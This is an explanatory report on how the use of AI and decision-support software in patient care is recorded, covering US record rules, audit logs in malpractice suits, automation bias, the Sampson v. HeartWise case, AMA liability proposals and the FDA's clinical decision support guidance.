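# Recording the Use of AI in Patient Care: Documentation Gaps, Clinical Judgment and Liability

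## What a medical record must show when software advises a clinician

A medical record is a hospital's or practice's account of a patient's condition and care, including the history, examination findings, test results, orders, notes and discharge summary. Most records are now electronic, and the screens that display them often show advice from software too. Programs that give a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient are called clinical decision support. They range from simple warnings about drug interactions to AI models that estimate the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The main US federal rule on the contents of hospital records dates from 1986, long before hospitals used such models, and it mostly covers what people find, order and write.

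### What the record and its signature are for

Clinicians rely on the medical record to learn what the previous clinician found, did and planned. The record also supports the bill, and in a lawsuit it is usually the main evidence of what happened. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, requires participating hospitals to keep a record for everyone they evaluate or treat (CMS, 2020). The record must contain enough to justify the admission, support the diagnosis and describe the patient's progress. Each entry needs a date, a time and authentication by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service, and the hospital must keep the record for at least five years.

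The required contents include orders, nursing notes, radiology and laboratory reports, vital signs and other information that staff need to monitor the patient. A risk score from an AI model arguably falls under that last item, though the list does not mention such scores. The rule's provisions on software cover electronic order sets (ready-made bundles of orders) and the notices that a hospital's record system sends to a patient's other care providers at admission, discharge or transfer. The medical staff and the nursing and pharmacy leadership must approve the order sets beforehand and review them regularly.

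Authentication usually means a signature. CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), which instructs the contractors who check Medicare claims, defines a handwritten signature as a mark "signifying knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". When a scribe has written the note, the clinician's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care, and the scribe need not sign. CMS's fact sheet for clinicians, *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), added that the clinician did not need to document who had transcribed the entry. The agency revised the fact sheet in July 2025 to cover AI. According to *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*, a summary from LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, a clinician must now sign to authenticate any record transcribed by another party, including AI or dictation software.

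When clinicians sign off on a note, report or message, they adopt it as their own and become responsible for the text. Their signature doesn't show who or what wrote the text, or how closely they read it. Some systems add an attestation, an explicit statement (often a required click) that the clinician has reviewed the AI's output. This is a stronger claim than a signature alone, but it takes no longer to make.

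### How the software's advice arrives

The record a tool leaves depends largely on how its output enters care. Some tools analyse a scan or a test and return a report, or flag a suspicious area on the image. These tools make up most of the AI medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. The FDA's list had passed 1,250 entries, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide by lawyers at the US firm Jones Walker. Radiology has historically accounted for about three-quarters of the list. Staff can file a report from one of these tools in the chart like any other document.

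Risk scores and alerts are more fleeting. A model recalculates a number from the patient's data, and the result appears as a figure, a colour or a pop-up that the clinician can dismiss. Drafting tools enter by another route: an AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and similar software drafts replies to patients' messages. The draft turns into the record when the clinician signs it, and the earlier version may or may not survive. Chatbots sit furthest from the chart. A clinician can put a question to one in a browser tab or on a phone, and nothing about the exchange reaches the record unless the clinician writes it there. (Whether the FDA regulates a given tool as a medical device is a separate matter, and many of these tools fall outside its device rules.)

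AI use is now common among US physicians. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. It found that 72% had brought at least one use of AI into their practice, 9% were unsure what their practice offered, and 19% reported no use. The association's announcement, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), combines the first two groups to report that 81% use AI, against 38% in 2023. Comparing 38% with 72% is fairer but still rough, because the 2023 questionnaire had no separate answer for physicians who were unsure.

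In the AMA's survey, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to document visits or billing, and 28% to summarise charts. Another 19% used it to draft replies to patients, and 17% used it for help with diagnosis. These self-reports may miss risk scores, since a doctor may not think of a number in the corner of the screen as a tool they have adopted. Company figures are higher. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, puts its daily users at 40% of US doctors. That is hard to reconcile with the 39% who told the AMA that they use AI for research summaries at all. The 9% who were unsure also matter, because a physician who does not know which tools the practice runs cannot record that one of them influenced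 a decision.

### The four questions

Anyone who later wants to reconstruct the software's part in a decision needs answers to four questions:

1. Which tool ran, and in which version?
2. What output did it give?
3. When did the clinician see that output?
4. What did the clinician do with it, and why?

The Chambers guide, which lawyers wrote with proof in mind, advises clinicians to document the specific recommendation, their reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and any modifications. The record should also include the software version, because software changes. The FDA lets a manufacturer agree on a plan for future modifications and then make them without a new application, so the model a hospital runs on the day of a trial may differ from the one it ran on the day of care. Maliha, Gerke and colleagues (2021) describe algorithms that adjust themselves with every new input. Nobody can recover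 the old output of such a system by running it again.

In an invented case, a 67-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. The hospital's record system uses a model to recalculate her deterioration score every fifteen minutes. At 2:10 a.m. the score crosses the threshold, and a yellow banner appears at the top of her chart. At 2:40 the resident on call signs a note that does not mention the score. It says her heart rate is up, probably because of pain, and calls for more pain relief and a review in the morning. At 7:30 a nurse finds her confused, with very low blood pressure, and the patient goes to intensive care with sepsis.

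Perhaps the resident never opened the screen with the banner. Perhaps he saw it, examined her and judged it a false alarm. That would be an override, a decision not to follow what the software recommended or flagged, and it might have been reasonable. Or perhaps he looked just before 2:10, saw a reassuring number and stopped worrying. The note would be the same in each case, which is a problem for her care well before it matters in court. Knowing that the resident had considered a high score and discounted it would have given a nurse at 4 a.m. a reason to check again. One more line would have been enough: "Score high at 2:10, seen 2:35, abdomen soft, pain more likely, repeat observations at 4:00." The system could have added the model's name and version automatically.

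### The note, the audit log and the vendor's files

Because the signed note lacks the answers, the hospital or the family must look elsewhere, starting with the audit log, which lawyers usually call the audit trail. The record system creates this log automatically, separately from the clinical note, listing who saw or changed what, and when. Federal and state law require New York hospitals to keep one, as the Appellate Division, Second Department, a state intermediate appeals court, noted in *Vargas v Lee* (2019).

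*Gilbert v Highland Hosp* (2016), a real lawsuit in New York Supreme Court, Monroe County (a trial court, despite the name), resembles the invented one. According to the complaint, a woman came to an emergency department with severe abdominal pain and went home five or six hours later with a diagnosis of constipation. She died the next day of a twisted bowel. The chart did not show whether the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge, had reviewed her records before she left. The judge ordered the hospital to hand over the audit log. He also accepted the hospital's point that the log would show only what the physician had done in the electronic record.

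In the invented case, the log might show that the resident opened the chart at 2:35. It might also show that the banner was on the screen, but record systems vary widely in what they log beyond the legal minimum. No log can show that he noticed the banner or what he made of it. A printout of the chart may not help either. An attorney quoted in *Caution*, an article on printed health records, says that what clinicians read on the screen is often vastly different from the paper version that lawyers receive.

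The software's vendor may hold the rest: the model's version, the input data, the exact output and, for an AI scribe, perhaps the audio or the first draft. These files are not part of the chart as such, and the five-year federal minimum applies to the hospital's medical records, so how long the vendor keeps its files depends largely on the contract. The Chambers guide advises hospitals to cover data retention and algorithm updates in that contract. If the resident had asked a chatbot through a personal account, the only record might be a chat history held by a company that has no agreement with the hospital.

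A patient's lawyer obtains such files through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. Lawyers disagree about how easily the audit log comes with them. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, regards the log as part of the patient's record and says the defence should produce it. The Maine law firm Norman Hanson DeTroy argues in *Health Record Audit Trails* that the patient must ask for the log specifically and that a court must judge each request on its merits. New York courts have taken positions between these two. In *Vargas*, the Appellate Division, Second Department, ordered production because the log was reasonably likely to yield relevant evidence about care after a foot operation that ended in an amputation. A 2025 New York State court ruling was stricter. It required a plaintiff who wants the log before trying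 other means to make a good-faith showing that something is wrong with the records, such as missing pages.

Logs can also go missing. In *Harms v. Lewis*, hospital representatives swore that the audit logs were no longer available, but their later testimony contradicted parts of those statements and suggested that some of the information might still exist. In April 2026 the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, upheld an order for further disclosure. None of these disputes was about an AI model's output. The nearest precedent comes from insurance, where a federal court has ordered broad discovery into an algorithm that a large insurer used in denying coverage.

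### Automation bias

Even if the log shows that the resident looked at the score, it matters whether he weighed it or simply went along with it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over one's own reasoning or contrary evidence. A falsely low score can trigger it as easily as a false alarm, if the clinician takes the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong.

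Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts two ways of relying on a tool. In the sound one, the clinician forms a view before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. In the other, the output anchors the clinician's judgment, and the clinician defers to it in any disagreement. Sánchez presents these as the ends of a scale rather than as two types of doctor. Good software may make deference more likely. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, worries about systems that are right 90% of the time and rely on a human to catch the rest, according to the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient-safety agency.

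A signature looks the same at either end of Sánchez's scale. This is the main reason to ask clinicians to record why they acted as well as what they did. A colleague or a court can test a stated reason, such as a soft abdomen.

### Negligence, and who may be sued

A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law can compensate. The resident plainly owed the woman on the ward a duty. A clinician breaches that duty, and is negligent, by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent clinician would have done in the circumstances. To settle causation, the court must decide whether treatment at 2:40 would have kept her out of intensive care. If the software gave bad advice, the court must also decide how much of the harm came from that advice and how much from the doctor's independent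 judgment.

Relying on software in good faith does not excuse a doctor whose care falls below the standard. Maliha and colleagues conclude that physicians must apply the standard of care independently, whatever the algorithm's output. There was little case law on AI when they wrote, so they reasoned from older disputes. Courts had let claims proceed against practitioners who relied on an intake form that did not ask for a complete history, and many were reluctant to accept a technician's or manufacturer's mistake as an excuse for malpractice. Likewise, a high score should not by itself prove that the resident was negligent if a competent doctor with the same findings would have discounted it.

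The hospital can be liable for its own negligence, such as failing to vet the tool or train its staff. Maliha and colleagues imagine a hospital with mostly elderly patients that buys a blood-pressure algorithm trained on young, healthy people. The hospital can also be liable for an employee's negligence, which is called vicarious liability. Some courts extend this to doctors the hospital does not employ, because a patient in an emergency department chooses the hospital but rarely the doctor.

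Claims against the vendor usually rest on product liability, for a defective design or a failure to warn. The results are inconsistent because product liability law was made for physical goods and is hard to apply to software. One court dismissed a claim against the maker of a surgical robot because the patient could not show how the robot's error messages and failure had caused his injuries. Another let stand a jury award against a developer whose software had made a catheter keep burning heart tissue. Vendors may invoke the learned-intermediary doctrine, which can shield a developer when a clinician independently evaluates the output before acting on it, but the note does not record whether the resident did so.

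At the start of a case the family cannot know whose failure it was, so they have good reason to sue all three, and evidence that clears one defendant may implicate another. A line in the record showing that the resident considered the score and rejected it on clinical grounds helps the vendor, and may also help the resident if the grounds were good. Physicians are aware of their liability risk. When the AMA asked them to rank seven regulatory actions that would increase their trust in AI, clear liability rules ranked highest on average, and 31% put them first.

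*National Study Highlights the Magnitude of Clinical Documentation Errors on Malpractice Risk* (2024), from the malpractice insurer CRICO, covers more than 65,000 US cases that closed between 2014 and 2023. One in five involved a documentation failure, and those cases had more than twice the odds of ending in a payment. A missing rationale was among the errors associated with higher odds. Documentation failures may not explain the whole difference. The Betsy Lehman Center reported from the same data that half of the cases with such failures involved severe injury or death, compared with 41% of the others, and worse injuries may well lead to more payments. Most of the cases also arose before AI drafts and chatbots were common, so the figures reflect the effect of leaving out reasons in general and cannot isolate the effect of leaving out the software's advice.

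## Sampson v. HeartWise: a software report read as a clean bill of health

Claims data cannot show how a software result gets mistaken for a clinical opinion, but testimony in an Alabama lawsuit lets us follow one such result from the scanner to the patient. In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, had his heart checked at a clinic that used a screening program from the company HeartWise. He received reassuring results in September and died in October of an inherited heart condition. His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued the company, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. The Alabama Supreme Court ruled on her appeal on 26 May 2023, and Justia publishes the full opinion as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*. The case had ended before trial, so no jury had weighed the evidence, and the justices had to read it in the widow's favour.

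### The tests and the report

Sampson's father had died the previous December, aged 56, of right ventricular dysplasia, a congenital heart defect. The family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Sampson's sister, a nurse, recommended the HeartWise clinic in Albertville, the only one near them. The clinic belonged to Isaac Health, a practice owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, and it ran the HeartWise program under licence.

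The program consisted of up to 31 tests, including blood tests, a lung function test, a three-minute stress test, an EKG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and several ultrasound scans, one of which examined the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Clinic staff carried out the tests and sent the measurements to Austin, Texas, where HeartWise employees typed them into the company's software. The software compared the data with protocols that a doctor at the University of Minnesota had developed, marked each result normal or abnormal, and generated a report for the doctor and the patient. HeartWise's representative testified that no independent doctor looked at the data before the report went back, because the company left clinical judgment to the clinic.

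These protocols were fixed rules, and the software did not use machine learning. Its output is therefore easier to check than that of most software hospitals now run, because anyone with the measurements and the protocols can reproduce it.

On 18 September Sampson came back with his mother, and a nurse practitioner went through the report with them. It recommended that he follow up on his weight, diet, smoking, poor sleep and anxiety. The ultrasound measurements and the EKG were both normal. According to his mother, the nurse practitioner told him in effect that he had a clean bill of health. When he asked whether that meant he was healthy and could go on and live his life, she said yes. She did not suggest any more heart tests. Seventeen days later he collapsed while working on a construction project at home and died the same day. A private autopsy found that he died of an abnormal heart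 rhythm caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a condition in which the heart muscle thickens.

### Two results, one word

The clinic's technician scanned Sampson's left ventricle and took measurements. The measurements went to Austin, but Saylor believed that the images did not. The software classified the measurements as normal, Saylor reviewed the report, and the nurse practitioner passed the result on. Saylor said in his deposition that no one had interpreted the film before Sampson died. "Normal" therefore meant only that certain dimensions, as one technician had measured them, fell within a range.

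Saylor read the EKG tracing himself and judged it normal, and the report marked it as interpreted by a medical provider. Nixon agreed with him, and so did Jared Ellis, a family doctor who testified as an expert for the widow. Her other expert, the cardiologist Joseph Salloum, thought the tracing so poor that he would have asked for a new one and declined to interpret it. The experts could disagree because a doctor had formed a view of the tracing that they could defend or attack, whereas nobody had formed a view of the ultrasound images.

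Yet Sampson received both results as the same word. The phrase about a medical provider was a crude form of provenance, meaning data that show where information came from, including the software and the person that produced it. The EKG result included the phrase, but the court quoted nothing like it for the ultrasound. A patient could hardly have worked out from a missing phrase that nobody had looked at the ultrasound images, and a busy nurse practitioner might not have either.

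Ellis also said that patients would not really understand that a limited ultrasound of the left ventricle leaves the rest of the heart unexamined. This mattered for the Sampsons because the father's disease takes its name from the right ventricle. Even an expert reading of the scan would have left much of the family's question open. HeartWise's brochure said an abnormal result might call for a complete echocardiogram, a full ultrasound of the heart, but a normal result gave nobody a reason to order one.

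It is much less clear that reading the images would have saved him. The complaint alleged that the scan was abnormal and that a thorough examination would have led to a defibrillator and long-term survival. But Ellis never testified that the software should have flagged a problem from the tests the clinic had performed. Salloum said that such a screening protocol could not tell him whether Sampson was at risk of sudden death. He blamed the choice of program. HeartWise looked for conditions such as narrowed neck arteries and aortic aneurysms, which are almost unknown at 29, and he thought it made no sense for Sampson and his mother to have the same screening.

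A better report could still have changed the conversation on 18 September. Suppose the entry had read, "Left ventricle measurements in range; images not read; right ventricle not examined." With that line and the father's history in front of her, the nurse practitioner would have had a reason to refer Sampson to a cardiologist and would have found it harder to tell him he was fine.

### What the court decided

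Alicia Sampson sued in September 2017. Alabama law allows a single claim for wrongful death, with punitive damages only, so her allegations of negligence and fraud were two theories in support of one claim. In September 2022, four days before the trial date, the trial judge granted summary judgment to every defendant on everything. (Summary judgment is a ruling without a trial, for cases in which the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide.) The Supreme Court upheld part of that judgment and reversed the rest:

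| Theory | Defendant | Result on appeal | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | HeartWise | Failed | Reading scans and diagnosing were the doctors' job, and there was no evidence that the company had done its own job badly |
| Fraud | HeartWise | Revived, 8–1 | Enough evidence that Sampson had relied on the company's website |
| Negligence | Isaac Health and the two doctors | Revived, 7–2 | They had never asked for summary judgment on it |
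| Fraud | Isaac Health | Failed | No evidence that the sign and brochures in the waiting room changed what Sampson did |

The justices revived the negligence theory against the doctors on purely procedural grounds. The doctors had joined HeartWise's motion only as far as it concerned fraud, as they admitted on appeal. The justices did not consider whether it was careless to leave the images unread, or to put a 29-year-old through the program at all. The two dissenters on this point thought the widow should first have asked the trial judge to correct the mistake.

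*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, an Axios article (Bettelheim, 2026), reported that the developer was not held liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This is right about part of the negligence ruling, but the licence was only one of several reasons the negligence theory failed. The article also omits the fraud theory, on which the company had to go back to the trial court.

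There seems to be no published decision from after the case returned to the trial court, and the parties may have settled or dropped it. *Sampson* is therefore not evidence that the software company was finally cleared or that it paid.

### The licence and the company's duty

To show that HeartWise owed her husband a duty of care, she relied on an earlier Alabama case about a vending machine that had electrocuted a child. The court in that case held that a company that takes on a duty by contract may also owe that duty to people outside the contract if it can foresee that doing the work badly will hurt them. The widow argued that HeartWise owed patients accurate reports because it knew the clinic would rely on them.

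The justices accepted that a material mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient. They then looked to the licence to determine HeartWise's duties, which were to supply the software, enter the data correctly and send back the report. Under clause 2.4, Isaac Health kept "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise could therefore be responsible only for entering data incorrectly or using inaccurate protocols. The widow had not alleged either mistake and had no evidence of one.

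On appeal she also argued that HeartWise had designed its set of tests negligently, but her complaint had not mentioned design and her experts did not support the point. Salloum said more than once that he was criticising the clinic and not HeartWise. Most of her allegations concerned medical care, such as a missed diagnosis and a misread EKG. Alabama's malpractice statute governs those allegations, and both sides agreed that HeartWise was not a health-care provider under it.

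Clauses like 2.4 therefore give vendors useful but limited protection. The licence helped to define what the company owed Sampson even though he was not a party to it, but it did not remove the company's responsibility for its own data entry and rules. A family with proof of a mistyped measurement, or with an expert prepared to say that a cut-off was wrong, would have had a much stronger case. Most of that evidence would be in the vendor's files, in the data as entered and the version of the protocols in force that day.

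### Screening for the court, diagnosis for the customer

HeartWise's defence was that its program screens and doctors judge. Its brief compared the software to an x-ray, a laboratory test, a blood pressure monitor and an EKG, all of which give a doctor something to interpret. For many of the 31 tests the comparison is fair. Doctors accept a laboratory value within the reference range without examining the blood themselves, and nobody thinks them negligent for it. The x-ray is the weak part of the argument. Somebody has to read an x-ray, and by Saylor's account nobody read the ultrasound. The company assumed a step that never took place, and its own label made the omission hard to notice. HeartWise may not have known that the images were going unread, but it could have printed "measurements only" beside the result. (A similar assumption, that a clinician can independently review the basis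 of the advice, is part of the FDA's test for which decision support escapes regulation as a medical device.)

HeartWise's brochure made a more ambitious claim to patients, that the assessment eliminated "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for many conditions, including heart disease, although the brochure also called the program a screening. Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably looked at the company's website together before booking. When she and her son saw the sign in the waiting room, she told him that the tests covered everything.

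The evidence that Sampson relied on any of this was thin. On the clinic's form, he wrote that his sister had told him about it, and he left the box for the internet blank. His mother did not know what he had read on the website, and she agreed that he would have gone there on his sister's recommendation alone. Justice Greg Cook would have rejected the fraud theory on this evidence. The majority found the mother's testimony somewhat contradictory but sufficient to send to a jury. It did not decide whether the advertising was false or whether it contributed to the death, because the defendants had not raised those points in the trial court.

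Even if this theory is weak, it creates a problem for a software company that the negligence theory did not. A licence clause that leaves decisions to doctors does not answer the claim of a patient who saw the advertising but never saw the licence. A company that tells courts its product only assists doctors has good reason to tell patients the same thing.

### The AMA's call to move liability

Contracts also settle who pays when a patient sues. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover the other's losses, and the wording depends largely on bargaining power. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says AI vendors may resist making broad promises, especially when they use a client's data to improve models for other clients. A small practice like Isaac Health is unlikely to get a broad promise.

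The American Medical Association wants legislators to change the law. AMA documents show that it has sought to limit doctors' liability for AI since at least November 2023, when its board approved principles on the subject. It became much more specific in 2026. On 13 October it published a non-binding framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, notes that it assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A separate liability framework followed later that month. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reported that it divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

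The association's House of Delegates, which sets its policy, went further on 9 November. It resolved that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. The delegates also want laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who reject its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. (Researchers have used mock juries to test how jurors view a doctor who overrides the software.) Bettelheim lists other demands. Physicians who use a product as intended should not be liable when it injures a patient. Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they require a particular tool. AI companies should be required to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance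 data.

The AMA's argument is strongest when the doctor cannot check the software's work. One of its examples is a system that makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the doctor may be unable to verify. It is unfair to treat that doctor as having made a free choice. But the AMA also insists on the doctor's authority. In June it adopted policies to keep clinical AI under physician oversight, and its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment", according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. A vendor's lawyer will quote that line, because it is close to what HeartWise argued. The two positions can be reconciled, since a doctor may have the final say without being able to check everything behind a recommendation, but a court would need to know whether the doctor could have checked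 it.

The new policy would probably not have protected the doctors in *Sampson*. No expert testified that the software was defective. Nixon and Saylor owned the practice that licensed it, so nobody had imposed it on them. It is also not clear that they used it as intended, since Salloum gave evidence that the program was for people in their fifties. Saylor could presumably have looked at the images, which his own staff had produced. The policy's demand for disclosure of limitations would have helped most. If the report had stated the intended age group and which parts of the heart it left out, both the doctors and the family might have acted differently.

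To claim protection for using a tool "as intended," a doctor would also need records showing which tool ran, on what sort of patient, and what the doctor did with the result. For now these are only lobbying positions. A 2026 California law instead regulates health facilities, requiring them to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI tools, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026).

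Hospitals and device makers have pressed their own cases with the FDA, which is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework, more than they have answered the AMA. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, arguing that opaque software makes flaws hard for a hospital to find. That is a reasonable point about monitoring, but it does not address the AMA's demand that hospitals be accountable for tools they make compulsory. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It also opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. The outcome matters to patients because monitoring data are among the few things that could prove the kind of error for which the Alabama court was still willing to hold a software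 company responsible.

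## The FDA's line between advice to a clinician and a medical device

HeartWise told the Alabama court that its program did the screening and doctors made the judgments. Congress had already written a similar division of labour into federal law. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, on the theory that a clinician who can check the basis for the advice is a sufficient safeguard. The FDA can require a manufacturer to show that a device is safe and effective before selling it. Software outside the definition needs no such review, so a hospital may buy it without any outside body having tested it.

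### The four conditions

The wording is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*. The FDA counts four conditions, and software must meet them all:

1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
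3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health-care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on any of them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The first two conditions sort software by the data it uses. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), its guidance on interpreting the Act, classes a single blood glucose result as medical information and the stream of readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. A radiologist's written report is also medical information, but the scan is an image, so a program that measures a tumour on the scan is a device, however well it explains its results. The third condition excludes software that advises patients or their carers. Labelling a product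 a screening tool does not change how these conditions apply.

The fourth condition, that the doctor can check the software's advice, reflects the reasoning behind the exemption. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the data it needs, and how its developers built and tested it. The output should also point out anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. These are recommendations, and developers may let the doctor check the advice in another way, but the FDA makes no exception for complex or proprietary software.

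One of the FDA's examples shows how strict this requirement can be. A program takes information from a woman's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to study the evidence, but the FDA still counts the program as a device. The doctor cannot tell which information it used, whether the developers tested it on independent data, or which variables drove the recommendation.

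### The 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision

In 2022 the FDA read the third condition narrowly. It considered software to be directing the doctor if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, or if it was meant for time-critical decisions. A risk score for a particular disease counted as a specific output, so it also failed the condition. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022), a law firm's analysis, noted that excluding specific outputs and urgent decisions was new and could narrow the exemption.

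Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions without a basis in the statute and was holding back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). They had a point about the text, since the Act covers "recommendations" without setting a minimum number, and the third condition does not mention time. Urgency fits the fourth condition much better, because a doctor in a hurry can't review much.

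The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026. The commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes it as unusual for the agency to make more than minor changes without asking for public comment. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance to remove leftover references to time-critical decisions.

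| Point | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the third condition | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Time-critical decision | Fails the third and fourth conditions | Fails the fourth |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails the third condition | Longer-term scores can benefit from the same non-enforcement policy; scores for immediate danger remain regulated |
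| Explaining the method | Summary of the "logic or methods" | Summary of the "general approach" |

Under its policy on single recommendations, the FDA says it will not enforce device requirements, an approach known as enforcement discretion. The software remains a device in law, and a later FDA leadership could withdraw the policy as quickly as this one adopted it. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the slides for an FDA webinar in March, gives examples of where the policy applies. The agency will not enforce the requirements for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, it stays under FDA oversight. A tool that recommends one antibiotic is also a low enforcement priority, unless it analyses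 laboratory signals to identify the infection.

This is sensible in one respect, because under the 2022 reading a developer could presumably have kept an antibiotic tool out of regulation by adding a second, worse drug to the list. But in practice the software will often decide that only one option is appropriate. One of the webinar's examples is a tool that normally lists several possible diagnoses but gives just one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Such a tool is ruling out the alternatives, which is much of what a doctor does in making a diagnosis.

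In 2022 the FDA warned that automation bias may be more likely when software offers a single answer instead of a list of options. The 2026 guidance's passage on automation bias, under the fourth condition, keeps the warning about urgency and lists the level of automation as a factor, but omits the sentence about single answers.

### Two tools, worked through

A tool for patients with kidney failure, modelled on one of the FDA's examples, could read the diagnosis, laboratory results and age from the record and list haemodialysis, peritoneal dialysis and referral for a transplant as options. Beside each option it would show the guideline and its date, mark which of the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and flag one expected test result as missing.

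The tool uses finished laboratory results and no images or signals, so it meets the first two conditions. It meets the third because it gives a doctor a list. The FDA's example assumes that the decision isn't urgent and that the doctor has been trained to understand the guideline. Because the tool also displays the reasons on the screen, it meets the fourth condition and is not a device.

The deterioration score for the 67-year-old woman on the surgical ward, by contrast, is a device if the banner shows only a number and the word "high". Whether it meets the first condition depends on the data behind the number. Routine vital signs that nurses take from time to time generally do not form a pattern, according to Faruq and Deoras, but the guidance classes software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as analysing one. The score fails the third condition because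 it is a specific output about one patient. It fails the fourth because the resident has little time and nothing to review, and for the same reason the non-enforcement policy does not cover it. The sepsis and stroke alarms on the FDA's own list are also devices.

Printing the reasons under the number would help the resident, but it probably wouldn't change the result, because the FDA doubts that people weigh other information properly when they must act immediately.

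The agency regulates only the second tool because it expects clinicians to give a real review to the first tool's output but not the second's. Device status puts duties mainly on the manufacturer and does not require the resident to record that he saw the score. The exemption does not require the kidney specialist to record that she read the guideline, either.

### Reviewable and reviewed

The kidney tool's advice is reviewable, meaning that a doctor could check the basis for it. The software stays exempt even if every doctor in the hospital ignores the explanation, because the statutory test is what the maker intends the software to enable. A developer can meet that test at the design stage.

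Suppose two doctors use the kidney tool. One opens the guideline, notices the missing test, orders it and then chooses peritoneal dialysis. The other chooses peritoneal dialysis because it is at the top of the list. Unless the first doctor writes down her reasoning, the two dialysis orders look the same. The FDA's guidance says developers may sometimes need usability testing. Such testing can show that people can find and understand the explanation, but not that the second doctor simply chose the first option listed.

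The Act's provision for bringing exempt software back under regulation has a similar limit. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can do so after finding that the software's use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. One factor to consider is whether the professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for the advice. Evidence that doctors had the opportunity and rarely took it might still count towards the likelihood of harm, but this part of the U.S. Code does not require anyone to collect it.

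In a lawsuit, the gap is likely to favour the vendor. A company that displayed its reasons can argue that the doctor had every chance to check them, and the display also kept its product outside device regulation. A doctor who did check has only her note to prove it. The exemption doesn't decide whether the vendor or the doctor was negligent, but it encourages vendors to build the explanation and gives them no reason to keep a record of whether doctors use it.

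For tools like this one the remedy looks cheap. The software already shows its inputs, the missing data and the match between patient and guideline. If the record system saved that screen with the order and added the version number, it would answer the first two of the four questions, which tool ran and what it said. A log entry when the doctor opened the explanation would help with the third. Only the doctor can supply the reason for the decision. (Federal certification rules for record systems have dealt separately with how vendors describe their algorithms.)

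### Is the exemption a good bargain?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. This is persuasive for much of the exempt software, such as warnings about drug interactions, reminders about overdue tests and lists of drugs that an insurer covers. Requiring FDA review of every guideline update would leave doctors with older advice without making anyone safer.

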